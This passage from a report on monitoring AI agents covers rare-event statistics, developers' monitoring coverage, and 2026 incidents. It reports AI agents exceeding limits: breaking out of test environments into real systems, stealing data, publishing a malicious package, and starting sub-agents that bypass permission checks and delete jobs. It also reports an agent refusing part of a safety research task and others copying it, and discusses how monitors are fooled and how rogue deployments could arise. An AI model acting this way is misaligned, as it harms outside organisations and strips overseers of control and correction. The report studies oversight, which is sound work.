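A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the model's labels by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. The best weight is about 0.7 for needless repeated calls but about 0.002 for dangerous runs, so the monitor's labels barely affect the estimate even when it catches 90 percent of those runs. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites earlier work in which prediction-powered inference sometimes did worse than ordinary statistics when there were very few human labels, and sets a minimum of 15 human labels. For a behaviour this rare, the number of dangerous runs among the labelled ones matters more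 than the total number of labels.

The company can do better with active inference, the approach from *Active Statistical Inference* in which the model's uncertainty guides which runs people label. At the extreme, close readers could check all 10,018 flagged runs and a random 1,000 of those that the first pass cleared. They would catch 18 dangerous runs a month. But the two that the first pass missed are among 990,000 cleared runs. Each cleared run in the sample has a weight of 990, so the standard error of the estimated total is still about 44. This plan catches more than five times as many dangerous runs as the 9,000 + 1,000 split, but its estimate of the total is no more precise.

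Recent versions of active inference make better use of the labels but don't remove this limit. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) chooses one item at a time from those people haven't yet labelled, and can update the model after each label. At each step, the method adds up the known labels and the model's predictions for the rest. It then adds the prediction error for the newly labelled item, divided by the chance of choosing that item. The average of these totals over all steps is unbiased, and every remaining item must keep a minimum chance of selection.

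On eight datasets, the method was usually more efficient than an earlier one that goes through the items in a fixed order, but simpler methods, including uniform sampling, sometimes did better. Wu and colleagues found that their basic formula sometimes underestimated the variance when there were few labels, so they added a correction. The correction uses only errors that people have already found, so it can't account for a kind of danger that hasn't yet appeared.

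Li and colleagues mixed in uniform sampling because uncertainty scores can be unreliable. Ma and Candès (2026) address the same problem in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*. Their method learns from data how strongly to favour uncertain cases, so it too requires examples of the model's mistakes.

All these methods also treat the human label as correct, so a company that corrects its monitor with one reviewer's label for each run will build that reviewer's mistakes into its estimate. Dobi and colleagues compared reviewers with experts' decisions and found that a majority vote of three people scored about 3 points higher than a single reviewer on F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct.

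### Making the model produce rare behaviour more often

If harmful runs are too rare to find in the records, researchers can try to produce more by giving the model the same request thousands of times and counting the harmful answers. But a one-in-100,000 event takes about a million samples to see 10 times. One way to use fewer samples is to alter the model so that it misbehaves more often and then correct the count. Importance sampling does this by weighting each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original was 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimated rate is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have only about a 5 percent chance of including even one harmful answer.

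In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested importance sampling on five openly available models. They altered each model by shifting its internal activations, choosing a shift size that kept the variance of the estimates low. They then compared the results with those from 10,000 direct samples for each of 313 harmful requests. Importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

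The direct samples also showed that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when the researchers took its most likely answer to each. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

The weighted-ensemble method does not change the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts it from physics simulations. The program starts many answers at once and pauses at intervals to compare them. If a group has few unfinished answers and may be heading towards the rare behaviour, the program copies its answers. It also drops some answers from crowded groups, and adjusts the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

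Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look suspicious, and each answer has a weight of 0.001. The program could replace the 10 with 500 copies, each with a weight of 0.00002, and cut the other 990 to 500. If 50 of the suspicious copies end in harm and no other answers do, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.00002, or 1 in 1,000. The estimate is right on average however the program groups the answers, but poor grouping makes it noisier.

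The table compares the two methods in tests by Liu, Didier and colleagues. Each error is the difference between a method's average estimate and the rate from direct sampling.

| Test | Rate from direct sampling | Samples per estimate | Error of weighted ensemble | Error of importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories, small model | 1.24 in 100,000 | 14,336 | 1 to 4% with the best settings | 35% |
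| Disinformation, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 1,024 | 14% | 31% |
| Hate and harassment, Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 1,024 | 16% | 44% |
| Illegal goods, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25% | 1,024 | 26% | 129% |

The errors in the first row look better than they are. Direct sampling found only 13 toxic stories in about a million samples, so its rate could easily be off by a quarter. Single estimates also varied by more than the rate they were meant to measure, and the errors are small only after averaging 40 attempts. Measured by this variation, the best settings made each sample worth about two direct samples, while poor settings did worse than direct sampling. Importance sampling also varied more than direct sampling would have in this test, so the tenfold savings Angell and colleagues found don't carry over to every model and task.

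Weighted ensembles also give more accurate estimates if the definition of harm changes. Liu, Didier and colleagues broadened what counted as toxic and reused the old samples. The weighted-ensemble estimates were off by 1 to 14 percent, while estimates from methods that had steered towards the old definition were off by about 60 percent because their samples contained too few of the stories that now counted as toxic. A company that changes its definition of a dangerous run will have the same problem with a sample chosen by an old risk score.

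An altered model also has to misbehave in the same ways as the original, because the estimate will miss any kind of harmful answer that the altered model never gives. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested this with a billion answers from a small model, which included true examples of behaviours as rare as 1 in 100,000. No method they tried was both efficient and faithful to the original's mix of bad answers.

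In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) looked at even rarer events, with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They found that some methods often returned zero and another tended to overestimate. They argue that the choice of method should depend on which mistake is worse, so a safety auditor might prefer a method that overestimates.

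### Why the rate in a test may not be the rate in use

Even a perfect estimate of this kind describes only how a model responds to particular requests. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, the most harmful rewording raised the estimated rate for Phi-4 from about 1 in a million to 19 percent. They predicted the worst rates among new requests quite well from a sample of earlier ones, but both came from the same set of rewordings.

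The mix of requests can therefore matter more than the precision of each estimate. Suppose an agent causes harm in one typical run in a million, but in 2 percent of runs where a tool it needs has refused permission. If a company has a million runs a month and 1,000 of them involve such a refusal, about 20 of those will cause harm, compared with about one of all the others. A test that leaves out the refusals would lead to an estimate of one harmful run a month instead of 21.

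In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate artificial prompts from a fixed distribution and estimate how often a model writes far too much or repeats itself. This lets them compare models under the same conditions without access to the models' internals. They state that their rates do not estimate how common a behaviour is in real use, and the rates changed substantially when they used a different distribution of prompts. They also point out that OpenAI's simulations of real use, which start from realistic conversations, lose precision when a behaviour is rare enough.

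Agents add further difficulties. Angell and colleagues studied single answers from models that don't reason before they reply, whereas an agent's behaviour also depends on what its tools return. They suggest extending importance sampling to conversations by multiplying together the weights for each turn, but over a long run the product could become extreme. If the altered model were twice as likely as the original to take each of 20 steps, the run's weight would be about one millionth.

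A company could combine a random sample of its records with targeted tests. Each kind of task and tool failure is common enough that a modest sample gives a good estimate of how often it occurs. The company could then use a test environment to recreate the situations that look most dangerous, run the agent many times in each, multiply each rate of harm by how often the situation arises, and add the results. The total would leave out any dangerous situation the company had not thought to recreate.

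## How much of their own agents' work do AI developers check?

AI developers face the same choice as the company in the example, but with higher stakes, because their agents help train new models and carry out safety research. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes the usual arrangement, in which people examine what offline AI monitors flag and decide how to respond. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures for this work, and their monitors differ a good deal in how much they read.

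### Anthropic's five sampling rates

In April 2026, Anthropic used two monitors based on Claude Opus 4.6 to check its employees' use of Claude. One read single replies, including the agent's reasoning, without the prompt. The other read each reply with the full prompt, which normally contains the run so far. The last two columns of the table give the chance that a monitor reads at least one reply in a run, assuming that all the run's replies are of the kind described and that the monitor samples each one independently.

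| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share of replies read | Chance for a run of 10 replies | Chance for a run of 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common agent software, replies with written reasoning | Reply only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Other replies with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Reply only | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| Common agent software, replies with tool calls that take an action | Reply and prompt | 25% | 94% | almost 100% |
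| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Reply and prompt | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| An extra sample of all traffic | Reply and prompt | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% |

At a rate of 5 percent, a monitor reads at least one reply from most runs of 50 replies, but it judges that reply without seeing the user's request. The monitor that does see the context reads only 0.2 percent of replies, so it reads nothing from nine out of ten runs of the same length.

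Reading every reply without its prompt involves far less text than reading a quarter of the replies with their prompts. The reply-only monitor also serves as a first pass, since everything it flags goes to the monitor with context. However, the 100 percent rate excludes replies without written reasoning, and the two monitors cover most but not all employees.

The reply-only monitor flagged 1.2 percent of the internal traffic it read. The monitor with context flagged 0.3 percent early in the internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, and 1 percent later, after Anthropic let the monitor reason before answering. A second stage removes common kinds of false alarm. For the monitor with context, it discards 95 percent of the flags, leaving about 1 in 2,000 of the replies the monitor read. A tool summarises the remaining flags in layers and picks out the most worrying actions, and researchers who specialise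 in AI control read about 50 runs a week.

If the example company had the same rates per run, its million runs a month would produce 10,000 flags, and 500 would pass the second stage. That is about 115 a week, so reviewers who read 50 a week would see fewer than half of them. Which ones they read would depend heavily on how the tool ranks the runs. Anthropic's second stage focuses on the most serious risks, which is probably why it dropped two flagged incidents in which an agent had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs.

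Reading a run doesn't always lead to an investigation. When Anthropic's staff notice strange behaviour, they report it on the company's internal chat system and then decide how much effort to put into investigating it. They are less likely to pursue failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident. This is sensible for harmless oddities, but the first sign of a serious problem may also be rare and hard to interpret.

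### What Anthropic changed over the summer

Anthropic published a risk report in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the sampling rates had not changed since April, although Anthropic applied the 0.02 percent rate inconsistently. The monitor with context now used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and about half of the text from agent software reached it at some point. Researchers still read about 50 runs a week.

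By then there were probably many more runs to read. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its use of autonomous agents had already outgrown traditional approaches to access and monitoring by early April. If the number of runs kept growing while people read only as many as before, the share they read must have fallen.

In the August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, pose in high-stakes settings. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the rating rose from "very low" to "low" and that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The commentary calls the change a precaution, since Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

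On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of agents built on its frontier models. It was also developing controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. The announcement did not include new sampling rates. Rates in the monitoring system range from 0.02 to 100 percent, so Anthropic could be checking all of the additional work or very little of it.

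### Nearly every coding run at OpenAI

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic. Its main monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company's most powerful model at the time, which read everything each agent had seen and done, including its reasoning and tool calls. Other monitors, some based on older models, checked the same runs. The unmonitored 0.1 percent came mainly from custom-built tools and agents on employees' own machines.

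In five months, the system checked tens of millions of runs, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations set off a moderate alert, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation set off the highest-level alert, which is for behaviour such as coherent scheming, where an agent pursues a hidden plan of its own.

If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, no more than one run in 20,000 set off a moderate alert. At that rate, the example company would get at most 50 alerts a month and could easily read them all. A low alert rate may mean that agents behave well, the threshold is high, or the monitor misses things. By the rule of three, no top-level alerts in 20 million runs would put the rate of such behaviour below about 1 in 7 million, but only if the monitor would have recognised every case.

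About 1,000 alerts in five months is about 46 a week, almost the same as the number of runs Anthropic's researchers read. This may be a coincidence, and the figures don't measure quite the same thing. But both companies may have adjusted their systems to what their staff can handle, which is also how Naagarajan and Streif recommend setting a threshold. If so, wider monitoring mainly helps staff choose better which runs to read, rather than read more of them.

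Using the most powerful model as the monitor is risky because a scheming model might cover for another copy of itself. OpenAI's monitoring team accepted that risk for now. Most of the misbehaviour it saw came from agents too eager to complete a task or appear to have completed it, and the older models gave a partly separate check.

By October, OpenAI had built a system with more layers. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. If each layer passes on only part of what it receives, the system has the same advantages and limits as the two-stage systems described earlier. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic. These audits could show what the probes miss if they include runs that the probes cleared.

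In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was expanding its monitoring of models' reasoning. The new safety controls added about 20 percent to the computing needed during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. That is between the earlier estimates of the overhead of having Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2 read a coding session, though it may include controls other than monitoring.

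### What the percentages count

The table compares the two systems as the companies described them, with OpenAI's figures from March 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit that the coverage figure counts | Single replies | Internal coding traffic, with each run's full context |
| Share read with full context | 25% of replies that take an action in common agent software, 0.2% or less elsewhere | 99.9% |
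| Who examines the flags | AI control researchers | Safety oversight and security response staff |
| Amount for people to read | About 50 runs a week | About 46 moderate alerts a week |
| How soon | No time stated | More serious cases go to people within 30 minutes |
| Main work outside the figures | Training, most tests, some employees and some software | Custom and local set-ups, and anything other than coding |

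Neither column gives the share of all agent work that the company checks. OpenAI's 99.9 percent is a share of coding traffic only, so it doesn't measure how closely the company watched agents doing other work. Anthropic has said its April system covers the majority of agent use, but a run counts as covered even if a monitor read only some of its replies.

The location of the gaps matters as much as their size. Anthropic argues that the gaps in its monitoring have much the same effect as somewhat lower recall. When staff asked Mythos Preview to guess the most important weaknesses in the monitoring, it didn't mention the known ones, so Anthropic thinks the model is unlikely to exploit them. If it doesn't, a monitor that has 80 percent recall but doesn't cover a fifth of agent work would have an overall recall of 64 percent.

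This calculation assumes that dangerous runs are equally common inside and outside the covered traffic. They could be more common outside it even if no agent knows about the gap, perhaps because employees use unusual software for their most sensitive work. If runs in the uncovered fifth were five times as likely to be dangerous, they would include 56 percent of the dangerous runs, and overall recall would fall to about 36 percent.

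Such an effect would be much more limited at OpenAI, where only 0.1 percent of runs are uncovered. Even if those runs were 171 times as likely to be dangerous as the rest, like the risky group in the earlier example, they would include only about 15 percent of the dangerous runs.

Anthropic also acknowledges that its protection depends significantly on secrecy, and it removed details of the gaps from the public version of its report. It expects the monitoring to work less well against a model trained on data containing those details. Both companies still publish how much they monitor, and OpenAI's monitoring team hopes this will help make monitoring normal in the industry. The inspection games described earlier partly support publishing the amount of monitoring, since an inspector can announce the odds of a visit but should keep the dates secret, and disclosing a permanent gap is more like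 revealing a date when no inspector will come.

A company's coverage figure also leaves out any runs the company doesn't know about. METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI, studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and summarises the results in its *Progress Report* (2026). It had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies use and monitor agents. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

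METR found that the companies' monitors caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. It also found that the most advanced models had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, which makes reading that reasoning a promising way to monitor them. This supports Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions to show their monitors an agent's reasoning. Auto mode, Anthropic's blocking system for Claude Code, does not read the reasoning, but it judges single actions that users may not have approved, while the offline monitors also look for hidden aims.

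### Training and tests

Developers also run their models as agents during reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks in practice environments and a program rewards successful attempts. The models sometimes do harmful things during this training. In April, Anthropic's offline monitors did not cover it or most tests of its models. Anthropic used separate monitors for training, but warned that they might not reliably catch rare, serious incidents.

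It did keep records of every training run and most test runs, so investigators could review them later. Its researchers also spent tens of hours reading records from training and automated tests by hand. They chose a substantial minority of these records at random, by searching for particular text, or in other ways that didn't depend on a monitor's score. If a record takes about an hour to read, they would have read a few dozen in total, enough to reveal a common problem but not a rare one.

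Anthropic also reviews the practice environments. This can be a very efficient use of reading time, because one faulty environment can affect every run in it. But people had to judge each flagged environment, and Anthropic says that by spring 2026 problems were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

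In April, the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. During that time, it flagged more than 10 percent of those in use and put them back only after fixing them. At that rate, a random sample of 22 environments would have had a 90 percent chance of including a faulty one, so even a small audit could have shown the problem was common.

Anthropic's coverage of tests was weaker. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed a sample of the records automatically afterwards. It relied largely on the test environment's configuration to keep the model away from real computer systems. It changed its approach after Claude models gained unauthorised access to such systems in tests run by outside organisations.

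Cybersecurity tests should arguably have had one of the highest sampling rates. Anthropic points out that these tests reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times, often with the model's usual safeguards reduced. A risk score based only on facts known before the run could have put them in the risky group.

Anthropic now uses an AI classifier to flag attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending a task after one flag would disrupt agents doing useful work, but after a false alarm in a test, the developer usually only has to repeat the run. A developer can therefore set a lower threshold for flagging actions in tests than in its employees' daily work.

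The company also used its stored records to check recent internal tests of unreleased models. It found several configuration mistakes that models had exploited, but none that led to a break-in outside the test environment. In tests run with its own sandbox tools, which isolate a model from other systems, it found no model that had broken out to reach something it wasn't supposed to. The company could not have checked so broadly if it had kept only a small sample of the records.

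If training punishes runs that the monitor flags, the model may learn to stop misbehaving, but it may also learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. This problem doesn't arise when monitoring finished office work. Anthropic says it modified the classifier for use in training to avoid rewarding evasion. It paused its higher-risk training environments on unreleased models for several weeks while it built this classifier, and at the end of August some environments were still waiting for manual review or an updated version.

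OpenAI has also increased its control over training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November) separates research, internal use and public release. OpenAI relies mainly on isolated environments during research and closely monitors a model's behaviour once employees begin to use it.

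OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November announcement. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system stops the job automatically. OpenAI can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop it. An agent that acts every five seconds could therefore take about seven more steps after the order, in addition to any it took before anyone noticed.

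Outside testers keep their own records and run their own monitors, so a developer depends partly on their diligence. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously. The monitor should have information on which systems the test allows the model to access, and the organisation should end the test if the model accesses any others. This information gives the monitor some of the context that the model's replies alone don't provide.

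### Work for customers

The figures above concern the companies' own use of agents. In April, Anthropic relied on less systematic signs for work done outside the company, such as emails, social media posts and negative ratings in its apps. These have the same weakness as other user complaints.

Anthropic's generally available models have classifiers that scan customers' requests and the model's replies in real time, mainly for prohibited uses such as writing malware. The Google DeepMind probes described earlier also screen users' requests for hacking help. An agent that used an administrator's password to fix a sales report might not trigger either system, because nobody had asked it to do anything prohibited.

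Some harmful activity also becomes visible only across many requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a plan to move towards keeping data from the company's most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks whose individual steps look harmless. Anthropic reports that it caught several attacks on customers, carried out with stolen accounts or access keys, only by looking across many requests over time. The plan would affect customers whose agreements currently bar Anthropic from storing any of their data, and some of them have legal or commercial reasons to keep those agreements.

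## Why were some harmful agent actions in 2026 found so late?

In seven test runs, Claude models broke into the real computer systems of outside organisations. Anthropic had records of all seven, but took about seven months to find one from January and up to three months to find the others.

The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine belonging to a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside company called Irregular built the test environments. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic's released models have, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

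| Model | Runs | What it did outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Found a password on an outside machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target and took data about its users |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details leaked by one of them |
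| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real |

### From OpenAI's disclosure to a scan of 481 million records

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

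The search took about a day, so nearly all of the delay came before it began. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) therefore questions Anthropic's confidence that its monitoring would reveal a seriously misbehaving model.

Anthropic got no warning from outside either. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 published its package, automatically removed it within an hour, but the removal didn't alert Anthropic.

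In July, Anthropic relied on AI agents to search the records so that it could disclose the incidents quickly, and the agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including the January run. Staff found this set in August while collecting records for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. The missed runs had no chance of being included in the first search, so Anthropic could not have found the January incident by reading the other 141,006 runs more carefully.

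Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including training runs, tests unrelated to security, and the logs of agents started by other agents. The first stage flagged 9.2 million records (1.9 percent) with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed these in the second stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

The scan found all four known incidents, which is reassuring but statistically consistent with a recall as low as 47 percent. Its designers also knew what those incidents looked like. And because the first stage looked for internet access, the scan could easily have missed damage inside Anthropic's own systems.

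Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it started the larger scan, so The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, is misleading. The article makes a better point that companies have a legal duty to report an incident only once they know about it, and finding out can be expensive.

At the prices used earlier, if every record were 20,000 tokens long, Claude Haiku 5.5 could read the 9.2 million records for about $28,000 and all 481 million for about $1.4 million. Storing all of them would cost about $1,150 a month. The true costs would probably be higher, because a security test that runs for 10 hours or more produces a much longer record.

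The January incident also shows that a retention period can be too short for high-risk work. Keeping records for only 90 days is reasonable for many office tasks, but if Anthropic had done so, it would have lost the record of this incident by the start of May. When the search began in July, Anthropic would have had no records from before late April.

### Could routine sampling have found them?

Anthropic generally reviewed a sample of test records afterwards, but its posts about the incidents don't give the sample's size. If Anthropic had picked whole runs at random, a 1 percent sample would have had about a 7 percent chance of including at least one of the seven, according to the detection formula, and a 0.2 percent sample about a 1.4 percent chance. For a 95 percent chance, Anthropic would have had to read about 35 percent of all runs.

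The sources disagree about whether the 0.2 percent sampling rate applied. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at that rate. But Anthropic's April update indicates that its offline monitors did not cover most tests. The commentary may also be referring to different incidents, because it attributes the higher rating mainly to a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic later checked whether its internal monitors *would* have caught the runs, which fits better with the April account. The 0.2 percent figure is therefore a useful illustration, but it may not describe what Anthropic did.

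Common behaviour is much easier to find, as the institute's test shows. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, which it had deliberately given internet access. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real targets. At that rate, a random sample of 35 runs would have at least a 95 percent chance of including one of the ten. The institute reported the problem on 4 August. In Anthropic's first search, only about one run in 23,500 involved a break-in, roughly twice the base rate in the example company.

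Sampling single actions would have given Anthropic a better chance than sampling whole runs. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 2,000 actions, and the attack on the real company lasted for about 150 of them. The invented run used earlier to compare the two methods had almost the same numbers, so reading 0.2 percent of the actions would again have had about a 26 percent chance of including part of the attack.

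Simple rules could probably have done even better. The instructions said there was no internet access, so a successful connection to a public address was a clear sign that something was wrong. A program could have checked every run for such connections, much as the first stage of the later scan did. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the records or the network logs more thoroughly. The network logs would have been especially useful because they don't depend on how the model describes its surroundings.

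Another sign in the January run was that the model repeatedly tried to quit. It first tried to abort the task after accidentally making its target unreachable, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and it tried to give up seven more times. A rule that flagged repeated attempts to quit would have picked out this run for review, though it might also have picked out many harmless runs with broken tasks.

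### What the monitors would have flagged

Anthropic later tested several monitors on the records of the first three incidents. It has not yet studied the January incident in the same depth. The percentages in the table are shares of the model's actions.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New blocking monitor for escapes from test environments | Caught | Caught | Caught |
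| Cybersecurity classifiers for released models | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto mode | 66% blocked | 55% blocked | 7% blocked |
| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | About 1% flagged, so probably missed | About 50% flagged during the attack | Caught |
| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | About 50% flagged | No result given | Nothing flagged |

The results in the first two rows are less impressive than they look. Anthropic built the new blocking monitor after the July incidents to catch this kind of behaviour, so its success on those incidents is weak evidence that it would catch new ones. The cybersecurity classifiers raised an alarm within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack. Anthropic doesn't use them in security tests because they would also flag many harmless runs, and a monitor that flags nearly every run doesn't help reviewers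 choose which ones to read.

Auto mode would have blocked most of the actions in two of the incidents but few in the third. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode's instructions allow. Blocking an action also might not have ended the attack. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often tried similar actions after a block, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company.

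The most worrying result is that the offline monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions in the Mythos 5 run, roughly the rate at which an earlier version of the monitor flagged ordinary internal traffic. Throughout the run, the model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, and the monitor treated the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

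More sampling would not have solved this problem. Mythos 5 took about 1,800 actions after it decided to publish the package. The table shows what would happen if a monitor read a random sample of those actions and its flags were spread evenly through the run.

| Share of actions read | Chance of reading at least one | Chance of flagging at least one, with the reasoning | Chance of flagging at least one, without it |
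|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 97% | 3.5% | 83% |
| 1% | almost 100% | 16% | almost 100% |
| 100% | 100% | almost 100%, but only about 18 flags | 100%, with about 900 flags |

Even at 0.2 percent, the monitor would almost certainly have read part of the run. Reading everything would have produced some flags, but no more than the same amount of ordinary work might, so reviewers would have had little reason to pick this run. Removing the reasoning would have helped far more than reading five times as many actions.

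People at Anthropic had also relied too heavily on the model's reasoning. The July report said that Claude believed the registry was part of the simulation, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's statements.

One experiment suggests that the signs were fairly clear. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the run, without the earlier context, and the copies classified 79 percent of them as coming from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly identified only about 1 percent as signs of the real internet. A monitor that reads everything an agent has written may therefore sometimes do worse than one that sees much less.

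But monitors would miss other harmful actions if the reasoning were removed from every record. In the research model's run, the offline monitor flagged nothing when it could see only the instructions, tool calls and results. It caught the incident because the model had written about the harm. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had backed off, the model backed off again in only about 5 percent of attempts. If the run had gone slightly differently, the monitor might have flagged nothing.

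A company could run the offline monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either raised an alarm. In this test, that would have caught all three incidents. It would also cost more and produce more false alarms. Three incidents are too few to show how well it would work in general. Anthropic says it plans to make its offline monitoring harder to mislead, and has meanwhile added a classifier with instructions aimed at incidents like these.

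### A false police tip and a set of deleted jobs

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in October. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The delay probably came from selection, if nobody had looked at the run, or from follow-up, if someone had found it but was slow to report it. The two-month figure covers both detection and reporting, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed. Recording was probably not the main fault, because Anthropic could identify the model and what it had done. Judgement also seems an unlikely cause, since a false tip to the police is fairly easy to recognise as a problem.

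The fault is much clearer in a case from Anthropic's August risk report, described in the security blog's commentary. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's logging and offline monitors didn't cover this employee's use of AI. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that could skip permission checks. One of these deleted a large number of computing jobs, and Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing.

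The agent's actions weren't recorded, so neither a higher sampling rate nor a better monitor would have helped. People could notice the incident because of the damage, but the missing record limited the follow-up. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm it. If the agent had copied sensitive data instead, it might have caused no visible damage and gone unnoticed.

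Anthropic now has blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks. But according to a passage quoted by thezvi, its offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of the most sensitive clusters.

By contrast, a monitor did flag the two mass deletions mentioned in the previous section, but the second stage dropped them. That was a failure of judgement, which better recording would not have prevented.

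A company can sometimes make up for missing monitoring records if it has kept the original text. The commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) describes a setting that turned off a classifier for biological risks in a system used by about 50,000 contractors, and also stopped the system from logging what the classifier would have flagged. The setting was in place from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 133 million conversations. Anthropic had kept conversations from that period, so it could scan them later with Claude Sonnet 5. Staff checked 62 flagged conversations that were not deliberate tests and found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help.

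The same commentary describes a case where the record was complete and easy to read, but nobody opened it for three days. Several Claude agents were sharing a notebook while working on a safety research task. One objected to part of the task and wrote that it would stop looking for new methods and only refine existing ones. Other agents read the note and did the same.

The researchers were mostly following automatic scores, which still looked normal. They found the notes only after someone noticed that progress was slow and opened the notebook. The failure was in choosing what to check, and it would have been easy to prevent because the agents had written down what they were doing in plain language. Reading a few recent notebook entries each day would probably have been enough.

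## How can anyone find out what the selection is missing?

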